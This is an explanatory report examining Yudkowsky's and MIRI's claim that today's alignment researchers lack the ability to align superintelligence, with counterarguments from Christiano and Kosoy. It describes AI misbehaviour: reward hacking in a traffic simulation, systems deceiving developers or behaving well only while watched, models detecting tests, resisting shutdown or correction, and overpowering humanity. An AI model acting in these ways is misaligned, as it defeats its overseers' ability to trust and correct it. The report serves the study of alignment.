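# Are today's researchers able enough to solve AI alignment?

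## What is the alignment problem, and why would researchers' ability matter?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or humanity intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The hardest version concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies aim to build AI general enough to do anything a human can do. In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, explained that it expects superintelligence to follow quickly if they succeed.

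Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, have argued that the people now working on alignment lack the cognitive ability to solve it, and perhaps that all humans without artificially enhanced intelligence do. This report calls this the ability claim. Such claims are unusual in science. When a disease stays uncured, people ask about funding and time, but hardly anyone asks whether the biologists are clever enough. Yudkowsky asks this about alignment researchers because of how aligning a superintelligence would differ from ordinary engineering.

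### What it means to align a system

Any goals a modern AI system has come out of its training, in which a procedure written by its developers adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on some measure. The developers do not write the goals in directly. This can go wrong in two ways. The developers may choose a measure that differs from what they want, and avoiding this is called outer alignment. Inner alignment means avoiding a second problem, in which the measure is good but the system pursues something else that merely correlated with high scores during training. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and illustrates it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, and it produced people who like sugar and fat, a taste that led them to nutritious food until people invented junk food.

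*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows the outer kind of failure in a small experiment. In a traffic simulation, an AI-controlled car had to merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. The goal was short commutes, but the reward was for high average speed, which sounds equivalent. Small models slowed the traffic a little and merged. Larger models, trained on the same reward, stopped the car on the ramp and kept it there. The many cars on the highway then never had to brake, so average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The switch came abruptly at a certain model size, with so little warning in the smaller models' results that a tester who had seen only those would have approved the reward.

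Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including blood-glucose control and an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, larger models performed worse on the true goal, and in four of those five, performance dropped suddenly as model size increased. The effect was common in these settings but not universal. These were also toy systems, and the study compared separate models of different sizes rather than one system as it grew. The experimenters could also read the true score directly from the simulator, which nobody can do in the real world.

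Alignment differs from understanding ethics, because a system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having the values the test is about. It also differs from control, because enough safety measures might keep a misaligned system in check. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) acknowledges that researchers dispute whether any measures would be enough for a highly capable system.

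The standard for success is lower than the word "solve" suggests. The online resources for chapter 10 of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) define the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky sets an even lower standard in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022, with an opening since revised on MIRI's website), his best-known list of reasons for pessimism. He would accept a powerful AI that had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't require a mathematical proof or an exact match with human values. He thinks that even this can't be achieved at present.

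### Why most sciences can afford to be wrong

Engineers make mistakes constantly, but most don't matter much because they can fix the problem and try again. If a toaster has a flaw, they build another, and if code crashes, a programmer edits it and reruns it. Yudkowsky gives an example from machine learning in *AGI Ruin*. For decades, most researchers built neural networks with sigmoid functions, which are fragile and pass training signals poorly through many layers. The eventual replacement, the ReLU, is a very simple function that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The field lost some progress by using sigmoids for so long, but the mistake didn't kill anyone.

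This sort of blundering is tolerable when failures are visible, and people survive them and can correct the fault. Where all three conditions hold, patient researchers of ordinary talent will succeed without exceptional foresight, because bad ideas fail visibly whether or not anyone predicted the flaw.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes several projects that lacked one of the conditions (ASI is artificial superintelligence). NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, went silent three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve and collected in the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity. Tests on Earth could not reproduce those conditions exactly, so they did not reveal the fault. Controllers lost the ability to correct the Viking 1 lander in 1982, when a software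 update meant to spare its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could have repaired the mistake only through that antenna. In 1940 France discovered that the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, left a usable gap in the Ardennes forest, but the country fell before its army could apply the lesson.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argues that aligning a superintelligence meets none of the three conditions. His argument depends mostly on survival. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, and nobody could correct an alignment failure afterwards. Before then, developers can learn only from systems too weak to kill everyone, and what they learn has to hold for a system strong enough to do so.

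For a related reason, MIRI expects a sufficiently capable system to resist correction. A system that pursues a goal single-mindedly would treat being shut down or given a different goal as one more obstacle.

The case against visibility is more speculative. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argues that many alignment problems will not show up at safe levels of capability, such as a system behaving well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem falls in the middle of the order in which problems appear as systems grow stronger, about half of all the problems would first appear only after systems had begun to deceive. Yudkowsky offers the middle position as a guess, for want of anything better, but the general worry does not depend on it. A system that behaves well when it has little to gain from misbehaving may still misbehave when it has much more to gain, since it can tell the two situations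 apart. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of a co-worker named Bob who governs a town as mock dictator while the townspeople watch and can still throw him out. His good conduct there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. People outside MIRI share the concern. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, calls it the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave up his power to them.

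Today's models can already often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this ability among its evidence of growing deceptive capabilities. This supports Yudkowsky's argument only partly, because researchers noticed the behaviour in systems too weak to do much with it and can now work on tests that models cannot tell from real use. The *International AI Safety Report* also judges the evidence insufficient to say whether and how today's capabilities and tendencies would scale into a loss of control.

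Critics rely on this kind of early discovery. Readers who discussed *Irretrievability* online quoted several of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects developers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error." Sam Marks expects some systems to attempt deception before they are good at it, which would give researchers chances to try again. Joe Carlsmith argues that people can still learn from failures that fall short of extinction, and might catch an AI trying to take over.

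Yudkowsky grants that experiments teach something. Earlier space probes taught NASA a great deal, and without them the Mars Observer would have failed sooner. He denies that they teach enough. One commenter replied that the quarrel is then about a quantity, namely how much of what works on weaker systems carries over to stronger ones, and that nothing in the essay pins this quantity down. That seems right. The historical cases show that serious people with excellent theories can lose a project that allows one attempt. They don't give the odds for AI. (Another reader observed that Germany, too, had only one attempt in 1940, and its plan worked.)

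A project of this sort depends on how much the builders understand beforehand. Soares and Yudkowsky concede in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that engineers occasionally get such things right the first time when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories, but they say that AI has neither. Researchers' ability matters because a field that cannot retry can't learn which of its ideas are bad by watching them fail, so somebody has to foresee which problems will arise and tell a sound solution from an unsound one largely by thinking about it. Yudkowsky's doubts are about this work of discovery. He thinks that if people today had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

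### MIRI

MIRI came to this view after two decades on the problem. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He dropped that assumption after looking into it, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities concerned with extinction risk and with good reasoning. In 2013 it took up agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of goal-directed reasoning. From 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on a more engineering-heavy set of research directions, but the results disappointed its leaders. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This history comes from MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy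 Update*. MIRI still does a small amount of in-house alignment research, within a total budget of about $7 million a year, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025).

### Four explanations for an unsolved problem

The first reason MIRI gave for changing course was that it thought the field very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. By itself, that could be true even if today's researchers would solve alignment given another thirty years. If lack of time is the whole problem, slowing AI development would be enough to fix it.

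Another explanation is that too few people have tried, in which case the remedy is to recruit more. A reader who replied to MIRI's update guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the problem, and that many of them had similar intellectual backgrounds. The reader argued that such a small sample is weak evidence that the task is hopeless.

The same reader also suspected that the field, including MIRI, might be working with the wrong concepts. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light was thought to travel through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but did not complete the theory, because they would not give up the traditional notions of space and time. Einstein gave them up, and the subject then advanced quickly. If alignment is in a similar state,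 it needs people who start from different assumptions, and more years of work based on the old ones would be wasted.

Only the last explanation, that the researchers have too little ability, is the ability claim. It implies that they would still fall short with more time, more equally able colleagues and an open mind about their assumptions. According to a footnote to MIRI's update, Soares and Yudkowsky hold a similar view, that humanity should enhance its cognitive ability before attempting alignment. The reader who gave the ether example disagreed and thought that unenhanced people might succeed within ten years.

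Several of these explanations may be true at once, and they are hard to distinguish in practice. Lorentz and Poincaré were among the ablest scientists of their time, which suggests that wrong concepts can stop anyone. A defender of the ability claim can answer that the rarest ability is being able to get free of wrong concepts. Bad incentives, which Yudkowsky also blames in *AGI Ruin*, are a separate explanation, because a researcher who picks easy problems to get published and funded may be capable of solving hard ones.

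The ability claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that the people now in the field are not able enough. Abler people might exist elsewhere, such as in physics or mathematics, and the remedy would be to find them and persuade them to switch. The stronger version is that no unenhanced human is able enough. In that case recruitment cannot help, and the proposed remedy is human intelligence enhancement, which means raising cognitive ability by genetic, neural or other means. The stronger version implies the weaker, since everybody in the field is unenhanced, but not vice versa. The field's record is evidence about the weaker version, while the stronger one needs an argument about the upper limit of human talent, including the talent of people who have never worked on alignment.

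Yudkowsky's wording varies between the two versions. The current opening of *AGI Ruin* raises the possibility that alignment is too hard for the research community "as it exists today", which is the weaker version. The footnote in MIRI's update is closer to the stronger version, although advising humanity not to attempt something does not rule out that somebody would succeed. Both versions also depend on the conditions of the attempt. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that none of the difficulties on his list would be impossible for merely human science and engineering, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

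## What did Yudkowsky and MIRI claim, and how did the claim change?

Yudkowsky doubted the ability of AI researchers long before he gave up on alignment research. In a 2008 essay, "Above-Average AI Scientists", he judged that most of those then trying to build general AI were capable scientists by ordinary standards but well short of what the task needed. MIRI was apparently more optimistic about its own chances. A reader commenting on MIRI's 2024 strategy update recalled arguing with the institute in 2011 because it seemed overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. In 2024 the same reader thought MIRI was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is.

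By late 2021 Yudkowsky was publicly pessimistic about everyone's chances of solving alignment, including his own. But he gave different reasons then than he did in 2023, and the two sets of reasons suggest different remedies.

### 2021: too little time

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from invited guests, nearly all of them anonymous, in a chat room about AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and what anyone could still do about it. MIRI (2021) published a lightly edited transcript on 11 November. One guest asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the researchers if he were dictator. He first answered that he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out "through hard work alone". MIRI later listed the chat as background to a longer series of debates, with a summary that began with the word "grim".

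Much of the argument in MIRI's transcript is about time, although "hard work alone" sounds like a claim about ability. Yudkowsky expected that once one group could build AGI, a less careful group would be able to within three months to two years. To prevent the second group from building it, the first would need to use a very powerful AI, and he thought nobody could align one in that time. A guest asked whether stirring up public fear might slow the research. Yudkowsky asked, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" and doubted that it would gain more than a couple of years.

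Another guest asked whether the problem was mainly technical or social, and Yudkowsky said it was technical. The guest objected that humanity could in principle agree not to build the AI, which would make the problem a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and that the problem was technical at any plausible level of cooperation.

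Yudkowsky also complained that almost all the researchers were "bouncing off the real hard problems" because they preferred projects they knew would succeed and produce a paper. He made a few exceptions. Paul Christiano was trying to have foundational ideas, and although Yudkowsky considered them all wrong, he thought that with "another 10 of him, something might go right". Yudkowsky thought Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get too little done too late. He said more money would just produce more low-quality work.

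This is at most the weaker version of the ability claim. Someone who thought that no unenhanced human could contribute would have little reason to wish for ten more people like Christiano, who would also be unenhanced. Yudkowsky applied the claim to himself too. Steve Omohundro, the one guest who gave his name, proposed running only AI systems whose behaviour had been mathematically proven safe. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew how to state a theorem about today's networks that would rule out harm to people. He said that getting a system to do only the good kinds of reasoning would take "some feat of insight I don't presently possess".

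In 2021, a guest told Yudkowsky that he underrated small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that they actually disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was in total. He did not think he valued "the incremental power of solving small problems over decades" any less than the guest did.

A guest also mentioned genetic modification of humans as a technology that public opposition had slowed. Yudkowsky replied that public fear is unpredictable. He did not use the chance to recommend genetic modification as a way to get better alignment researchers.

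### 2022: "out of reach" of the field

Yudkowsky's harshest verdict on the field is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of lethalities he posted to online forums in June 2022. In item 38, he asserts that the lethal problems "are in fact out of reach" and that AI safety researchers are not being remotely productive on them. He gives two reasons. First, almost everyone in the field is there to work on problems where they can appear to succeed, publish and get funding. Second, the field lacks a recognition function, his term for the ability to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress. He thought a billion dollars would mostly buy noise, which would drown out whatever progress was happening elsewhere.

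As described earlier, Yudkowsky concedes near the top of the same post that no difficulty on the list would be impossible for "merely human science" with 100 years and unlimited retries. This doesn't conflict with item 38, which is about the existing field, with little time and no second chance.

Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky considers a world with a deadline but unlimited safe retries, and a world with unlimited time but only one critical try. He writes that either challenge on its own would be "terrifically humanity-threatening" by historical standards. So even in 2022, he did not think a long wait would make a single attempt safe.

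*AGI Ruin* also describes worlds that survive, though Yudkowsky adds that many of those would die anyway. People there started on the problem earlier, and half of those who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. Pointing out deadly problems in advance is "just what normal geniuses there do". He doesn't say that these people are enhanced, but they also differ from us in how responsibly they behave.

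In three later, more personal items, Yudkowsky doubts that he can train others to notice the difficulties unprompted, that hiring proven geniuses would work, and that anyone else could have written the list. MIRI's own web edition leaves out items 39 to 42, including these three, so his most explicit remarks about individual ability appear only in the forum version. MIRI kept most of item 38, without its number, but softened it slightly. Yudkowsky originally asked why researchers would try something harder "that they'll fail at", and the web edition, last updated on 21 May 2025, changes this to "that they're likely to fail at". The web edition also keeps the passage about 100 years and unlimited retries.

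Readers argued about how absolute Yudkowsky's pessimism was even before *AGI Ruin* appeared. In a discussion of the 2021 transcript, one reader took him to mean that people could in theory align systems built with current methods but almost certainly wouldn't, because "humans are bad at things". Another distinguished "impossible", which depends only on the problem, from "doomed", which also depends on who is working on it and how long they have. In those terms, Yudkowsky in 2022 thought alignment was doomed but said outright that it was not impossible.

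### 2023: decades would not be enough

Yudkowsky changed the claim in a short 2023 post titled with its opening words, *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get*. He wrote that he no longer believed humanity, as now organised, could solve alignment by working hard for 30 to 50 years. "You'd need intelligence augmentation first," he wrote. His reason was that this version of civilisation and its academic bureaucracy can't tell real alignment work from bogus work.

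The words "no longer" imply that he used to think several decades of hard work would be enough, which fits what he told the guest who defended small problems in 2021. But in 2023 he said that a generation or two of research would still fall short unless somebody first made the researchers smarter.

The change makes almost no difference to a forecast of what will happen if AI development continues. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with a single outlier at 52. If the median is roughly right, nobody will have 30 years, and the older argument about time is already enough to predict failure. The new claim matters only if something stops AI development for decades. People would then have to decide how to use the time, and if the new claim is right, more alignment research by the same sort of people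 would not be enough.

Yudkowsky said something similar in a 2023 podcast interview, recorded the day after *TIME* published his call for a moratorium on training more powerful AI. The host asked whether waiting a few years would allow enough time to solve alignment. "Alignment will not be solved in a few years," Yudkowsky replied, and said he hoped for human intelligence enhancement. He thought a sane planet would shut AI development down and work on making people smarter. He did not expect this planet to do so, and he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered humans to grow up and help.

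At this point he called enhancement a "Hail Mary" pass, meaning a desperate long shot, and listed others. One was to train people in brain scanners, using feedback, to rationalise less. Another was to scan a brain, simulate it on a computer and upgrade the copy. He also suggested releasing well-behaved chatbots on social media to spread sanity. Some of these would make people saner rather than cleverer, so he uses "intelligence" to cover more than an IQ test measures.

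In 2021, Yudkowsky could not see what a delay of a year or two would accomplish. Human enhancement would give a delay a purpose, if the delay were long enough for people to become smarter.

He put the advice more briefly in an online comment, writing that his message to humanity was "back off and augment", and not "back off and solve it with a clever theory". This rules out stopping AI and giving today's best theorists as long as they need, a plan that many people would find natural. One reader was surprised to hear this from him, having understood the whole point of the forum where they were writing to be that moderately clever people had some chance of producing new insights if they compared ideas for long enough.

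### Who at MIRI believed it

In January 2024 MIRI set out its new strategy. The main text argues that the field was short of time, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone being smarter. MIRI had become more doubtful that technical work would "have time to bear fruit" unless governments gave the field more time. It wanted a halt that would last until humanity's state of knowledge had "drastically changed".

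The ability claim appears in the footnote mentioned earlier as the view of only two people, Soares and Yudkowsky. In their view, people at humanity's "current level of cognitive ability" should pursue enhancement first, for example through uploading (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. According to the same footnote, people at MIRI have "different levels of hope" about alignment research, so it would be wrong to say that MIRI as an organisation held that humans are not clever enough. Its founder and its president held a view of that kind, but its official strategy did not depend on it.

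The two men may not have held it for the same reasons. Soares had proposed elsewhere that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and turn to brain emulation or cognitive enhancement. According to another footnote, regulators may struggle to determine when it is safe to resume work on AI, and turning to enhancement would largely avoid this problem because it has lower risks and clearer criteria for success. This argument for enhancement would apply even if unenhanced people could eventually solve alignment.

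A commenter who replied on MIRI's behalf said that, as far as they knew, Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had never flatly said that alignment is extremely difficult, and might be less surprised by a breakthrough. The commenter described some others at MIRI as "much more optimistic" than Soares. The commenter was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, but admitted that the case for government intervention would look much weaker without it.

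Lisa Thiergart, whom the update thanks for comments, dissented in its notes. She considered research MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and wanted it to hire more people for empirical work, partly to develop safety standards. She was disputing MIRI's priorities and did not mention intelligence, but her advice would be odd coming from someone who thought current researchers had little to contribute. There had been earlier disagreement too. In the argument over the 2021 transcript, a critic of Yudkowsky counted Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, among the researchers who believed it was possible to align systems built with current methods.

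### 2025 and 2026: beyond Einstein

By 2025, enhancement had become a leading part of Yudkowsky's public case. On 24 January 2025, The Trajectory released a 75-minute interview with him, *Eliezer Yudkowsky: Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, in a series on how to govern AGI.

People who discussed the interview online were unsure how smarter humans would help. One asked how a person with an IQ of 200 was supposed to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Another answered that the enhanced person would not need to control the AI, because they would design it to share humanity's aims. A third thought enhancement was unnecessary because alignment was a young field with a small budget and needed more time and money. The call for more time resembles the view that Yudkowsky gave up in 2023.

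Yudkowsky and Soares developed their position in "Why would making humans smarter help?", a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not think alignment is fundamentally unsolvable, but they think some problems can be "legitimately out of reach", either because even top scientists can't solve them or because they can't do so in time. In their view, people enhanced "one or two steps beyond" Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might begin to notice and correct their own errors of judgement, and so know when they had a solution.

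This standard is much higher than the earlier ones. In 2021 Yudkowsky had wished for ten more Christianos, and in 2022 for half of the string theorists. Now he and Soares were asking for people more able than Einstein, who would still need time. They write that enhancement might make it "possible at all" to solve alignment if a large number of enhanced researchers had years or decades to work on it. Such a team probably couldn't win a race against companies building unaligned AI.

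In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work out, and they recommend it as the most promising of several approaches. They also grant that a few unenhanced people have already done the kind of thinking they want. Einstein, for example, worked out general relativity mostly by reasoning from slight evidence, decades before satellite clocks could have confirmed it. So they don't say that no unenhanced human could ever do it, although they clearly would not count on finding one who could.

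Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability*, which discusses space probes and the Maginot Line, returns to the older argument about retries. He evidently kept that argument when he took up the newer one.

### Whether the statements are consistent

The claims are easier to compare with their conditions side by side.

| Year | Who does the work | Time allowed | Retries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
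| 2022 | The existing field | What is left before superintelligence | None | Out of reach |
| 2022 | Not specified | Unlimited | None | Still a threat to humanity |
| 2022 | Merely human science | 100 years | Unlimited | Not impossible |
| 2023 | Civilisation as it stands | 30 to 50 years | Not mentioned | Would not succeed |
| 2025 | Many enhanced researchers | Years or decades | None | Might succeed |

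The 2023 post does not mention retries, so it is unclear whether it contradicts Yudkowsky's 2022 concession about merely human science. It does if he meant that people need augmentation under any conditions. If he meant that they need it when they get only one critical try, the two statements are consistent, because people who can't learn from failure must rely on foresight instead.

The second reading is more likely, because nearly everything else he has written on the subject assumes a single critical try. Two years after the post, MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* still had the passage about 100 years under his name. *If Anyone Builds It* also says that greater intelligence is needed because, without retries, scientists' usual attachment to wrong theories is too dangerous to tolerate.

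On this reading, Yudkowsky changed his estimate of how far time alone can make up for the lack of retries. Though he had never thought time would make a single attempt safe, he had believed that a few decades of hard work would get civilisation to a solution. The recognition function helps explain why he stopped believing this. If a field can't tell good work from bad, another thirty years will produce more of both without making the field better at telling them apart. Yudkowsky used this argument against heavy funding of the field in item 38 in 2022, and a year later he applied it to time as well.

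He also changed his mind about where the fault lies, and these statements are harder to reconcile. In 2022 he blamed a particular research field and its incentives. The 2023 post blames "this version of civilization and academic bureaucracy", which is a complaint about institutions. A civilization with the same brains but better ways of judging research might do better, so it isn't obvious why the remedy should be to augment people's brains. He wrote only three sentences, which left no room to explain this. By 2025 the complaint was about "humans as a class being insufficiently savvy, careful, and self-aware", and augmentation is at least the right kind of remedy for that.

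## Can today's researchers tell a working solution from a failing one?

When Yudkowsky and Soares call humans insufficiently careful and self-aware, they are mainly criticising how people judge their own ideas. Researchers have plenty of ideas for aligning AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares think someone with a bad idea can feel as sure of it as someone with a good one. They write in If Anyone Builds It that humans haven't reached the level of intelligence at which believing they have a solution "strongly correlates with them actually having a solution". Their claim that today's researchers aren't able enough to solve alignment rests mainly on this point.

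### The argument step by step

As a list of premises with the conclusion last, the argument is:

1. The first critical try allows no correction.
2. Success therefore requires justified confidence beforehand. Developers need good reason to believe that the AI is aligned before they run it.
3. In new fields, human experts are often confident and wrong.
4. So human experts' confidence is not good enough.

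Premise 2 sets aside the possibility that developers run an AI they have no good reason to trust and survive by luck, because relying on luck is hardly a plan.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supports premise 3 by quoting the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI research its name. The organisers thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on at least one of several problems, including how to get machines to use language and improve themselves. Those problems took decades. In most fields such optimism does little harm, because the optimists fail, learn, and become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. If the first major failure in alignment kills everyone, there will be no such veterans, so Yudkowsky advises researchers to adopt their pessimism in advance.

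Yudkowsky has been confidently wrong too. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that physicists would be proved wrong about the existence of the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. The example supports premise 3, but it is also a reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is out of reach.

Stories like these show that able people can badly misjudge a new field, but not how often they do, because people remember the famous failures and nobody counts the confident predictions that came true. The step from premise 3 to the conclusion depends on that frequency, since people rely on doctors and bridge engineers even though they are sometimes confident and wrong.

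The conclusion also doesn't quite show that today's researchers lack the ability to solve alignment. That also requires assuming that more able researchers would judge solutions better and that nothing else would fix the problem, which is a separate question for later.

### Alchemists and Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with alchemy. Alchemists thought they were learning how to turn lead into gold. Such knowledge does exist: physicists can now do it by knocking particles out of the nuclei of lead atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares think that real knowledge should surely feel different from imaginary knowledge, and that in principle a person could tell which they had. But at humanity's actual level of skill, the alchemists "were reliably fooled".

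They give Einstein as an example of someone who could tell a working solution from a failing one, because of how he worked out general relativity. They grant that such people are rare "even among the world's best and brightest".

Yudkowsky and Soares chose Einstein and the alchemists knowing how both cases ended, and they included Einstein because he was right. To judge how far to trust a great physicist's confidence, we would also need to count the failed theories that great physicists were equally sure of. The alchemists are the more worrying case, because they were fooled for centuries even though they could repeat their experiments as often as they liked, which Yudkowsky says alignment researchers won't be able to do.

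Yudkowsky put the standard more bluntly in an online exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on mathematical theory. She had grouped him with people who hope to solve alignment on paper, and he objected that his advice was to "back off and augment". Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve the problem, and whether they would use anything other than clever theory and experiments on weak systems. Yudkowsky answered that they could solve it however they liked, "once they're past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He had guesses about the method but thought any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

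One reader objected that no science had ever made newcomers work out its foundations for themselves. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have derived quantum mechanics, but they did useful work once somebody else had. The objection rightly suggests that not every researcher has to be brilliant. But researchers still need some way to tell whether the foundations they are given are sound, and those physicists could use experiments to check.

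Taken literally, Yudkowsky's answer to Kosoy requires that researchers never be wrong when they expect success. A group that never expects success would trivially meet this standard. In *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares describe enhanced people who succeed whenever they expect to, but they also give a softer version, in which these people still make plenty of mistakes but aren't systematically overconfident. This version is weaker than it looks, because a researcher who gives each of five plans a 20% chance and sees four fail would meet it. Such odds would stop people from running a superintelligence on a false hope, which is valuable, but they wouldn't show which of the five plans works.

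### How good would the judgement have to be?

If few proposed solutions would work, experts can judge most proposals correctly and still endorse mostly bad ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of proposals would work, and that experts endorse 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would endorse 45 of the 50 that would work and 190 of the 950 that would fail. About 19% of the 235 endorsed proposals would work.

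These experts reject four out of five bad proposals, and a proposal they approve is nearly four times as likely to work as one picked at random. But bad proposals are so much more common than good ones that most of the ones they approve still fail.

Suppose a share *p* of proposals would work, and experts endorse a share *g* of those that would work and a share *b* of those that wouldn't. The chance that an endorsed proposal works is then *pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The table gives this chance for some illustrative values.

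| Proposals that would work | Good ones endorsed | Bad ones endorsed | Chance that an endorsed one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 100% | 20% | 21% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.7% | 50% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.25% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |

As the second row shows, getting better at spotting good proposals hardly helps, because nearly all the benefit comes from rejecting bad ones. To make an endorsement 95% reliable, the experts would have to approve only about one bad proposal in 400, where they now approve one in five. Yudkowsky would settle for slightly better than even odds of avoiding a catastrophe, but even that requires the experts to approve bad proposals less than a quarter as often as they do now.

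The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of proposals would work, and nobody knows the true share. If half of them would work, the same experts would be right 82% of the time. Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that he could see gaping holes in every candidate plan, would presumably choose a figure well below 5%.

A field can also check a proposal more than once. If four panels of these experts judge a proposal independently and all endorse it, the chance that it works rises from 19% to about 96%. The panels would reject about a third of the good proposals, but this would only lose time. So a field of fallible people could judge proposals very reliably without anyone becoming smarter.

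This assumes that the panels' errors are independent. Panels that share the same training and concepts tend to miss the same things, so the fourth panel adds little to the first. Suppose that 5% of bad proposals contain a flaw that nobody can detect beforehand, and that the panels judge everything else perfectly. They would approve all 50 good proposals and 47 or 48 bad ones, so only about half of the endorsed proposals would work, however many panels there were. The argument therefore depends on how many fatal flaws would escape every check people can make before the critical try.

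### What can researchers learn before the critical try?

Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. He accuses Yudkowsky of wrongly inferring from the first point that they can't learn anything this way. He writes that researchers can already study small models of alignment failures, aim for standards of understanding networks that they can't yet meet, and tackle unanswered theoretical questions. Work on any of these can visibly succeed or fail. If he is right, ordinary research could provide most of the confidence that premise 2 requires, and much less would depend on whether anyone feels they have solved the problem.

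He concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He also expects that on some of the broadest questions, people will have to depend more than scientists usually do on thinking carefully, with less help from experiments. He concludes that the missing feedback makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, which can carelessly push ahead, but does not make the science harder to the same degree.

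Yudkowsky argues that some failures appear only in dangerous systems, such as an AI trying to overpower its makers when it has a real chance of succeeding. Researchers could stage that situation for a weaker system. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that this would help if they could foresee all the later problems, reproduce them early, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system. He thinks this "sounds possibly kinda hard". He expects that training a weak system not to grab power in a staged scenario would produce a superficial patch that would break in a superintelligence.

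Christiano has a good reply about deception, the example that Yudkowsky uses most. He argues that researchers can study deceptive behaviour in advance because they already know what they are looking for. Yudkowsky guessed that half of all alignment problems appear only after deception does, but Christiano doesn't think this would change the odds much. If people fail to solve deception, they die whether or not there are other problems, and if they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them.

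The two men also disagree about how large the jump in ability will be from the last safe AI system to the first dangerous one. Christiano expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually rise, so that no system's good behaviour has to survive a huge jump. The last safe system would then be a fairly good guide to how the first dangerous one will behave. Yudkowsky expects rapid gains in ability that break several safeguards at about the same time. Gradual progress would make Christiano's case much stronger, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Even if each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, one of them will be the first that could win a fight with humanity, and its makers will have no record of how such a system behaves.

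Kosoy's position lies between theirs. She agrees with Christiano that experiments are valuable, but she thinks they are most valuable to people with a solid theory they can use to judge how far a result extends. Researchers don't have such a theory for modern AI. She expects researchers to learn something as systems get stronger, but worries that they won't learn enough in time.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

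Christiano also replies that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. A computer can take years to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number, but it can check a proposed answer with one multiplication. If alignment is like this, a field of ordinary talent could recognise a correct solution that it was unable to invent, and only one person or lucky team would need to find it. Christiano was writing about research proposed by AI systems, which raises extra difficulties, but the point applies to human proposals too.

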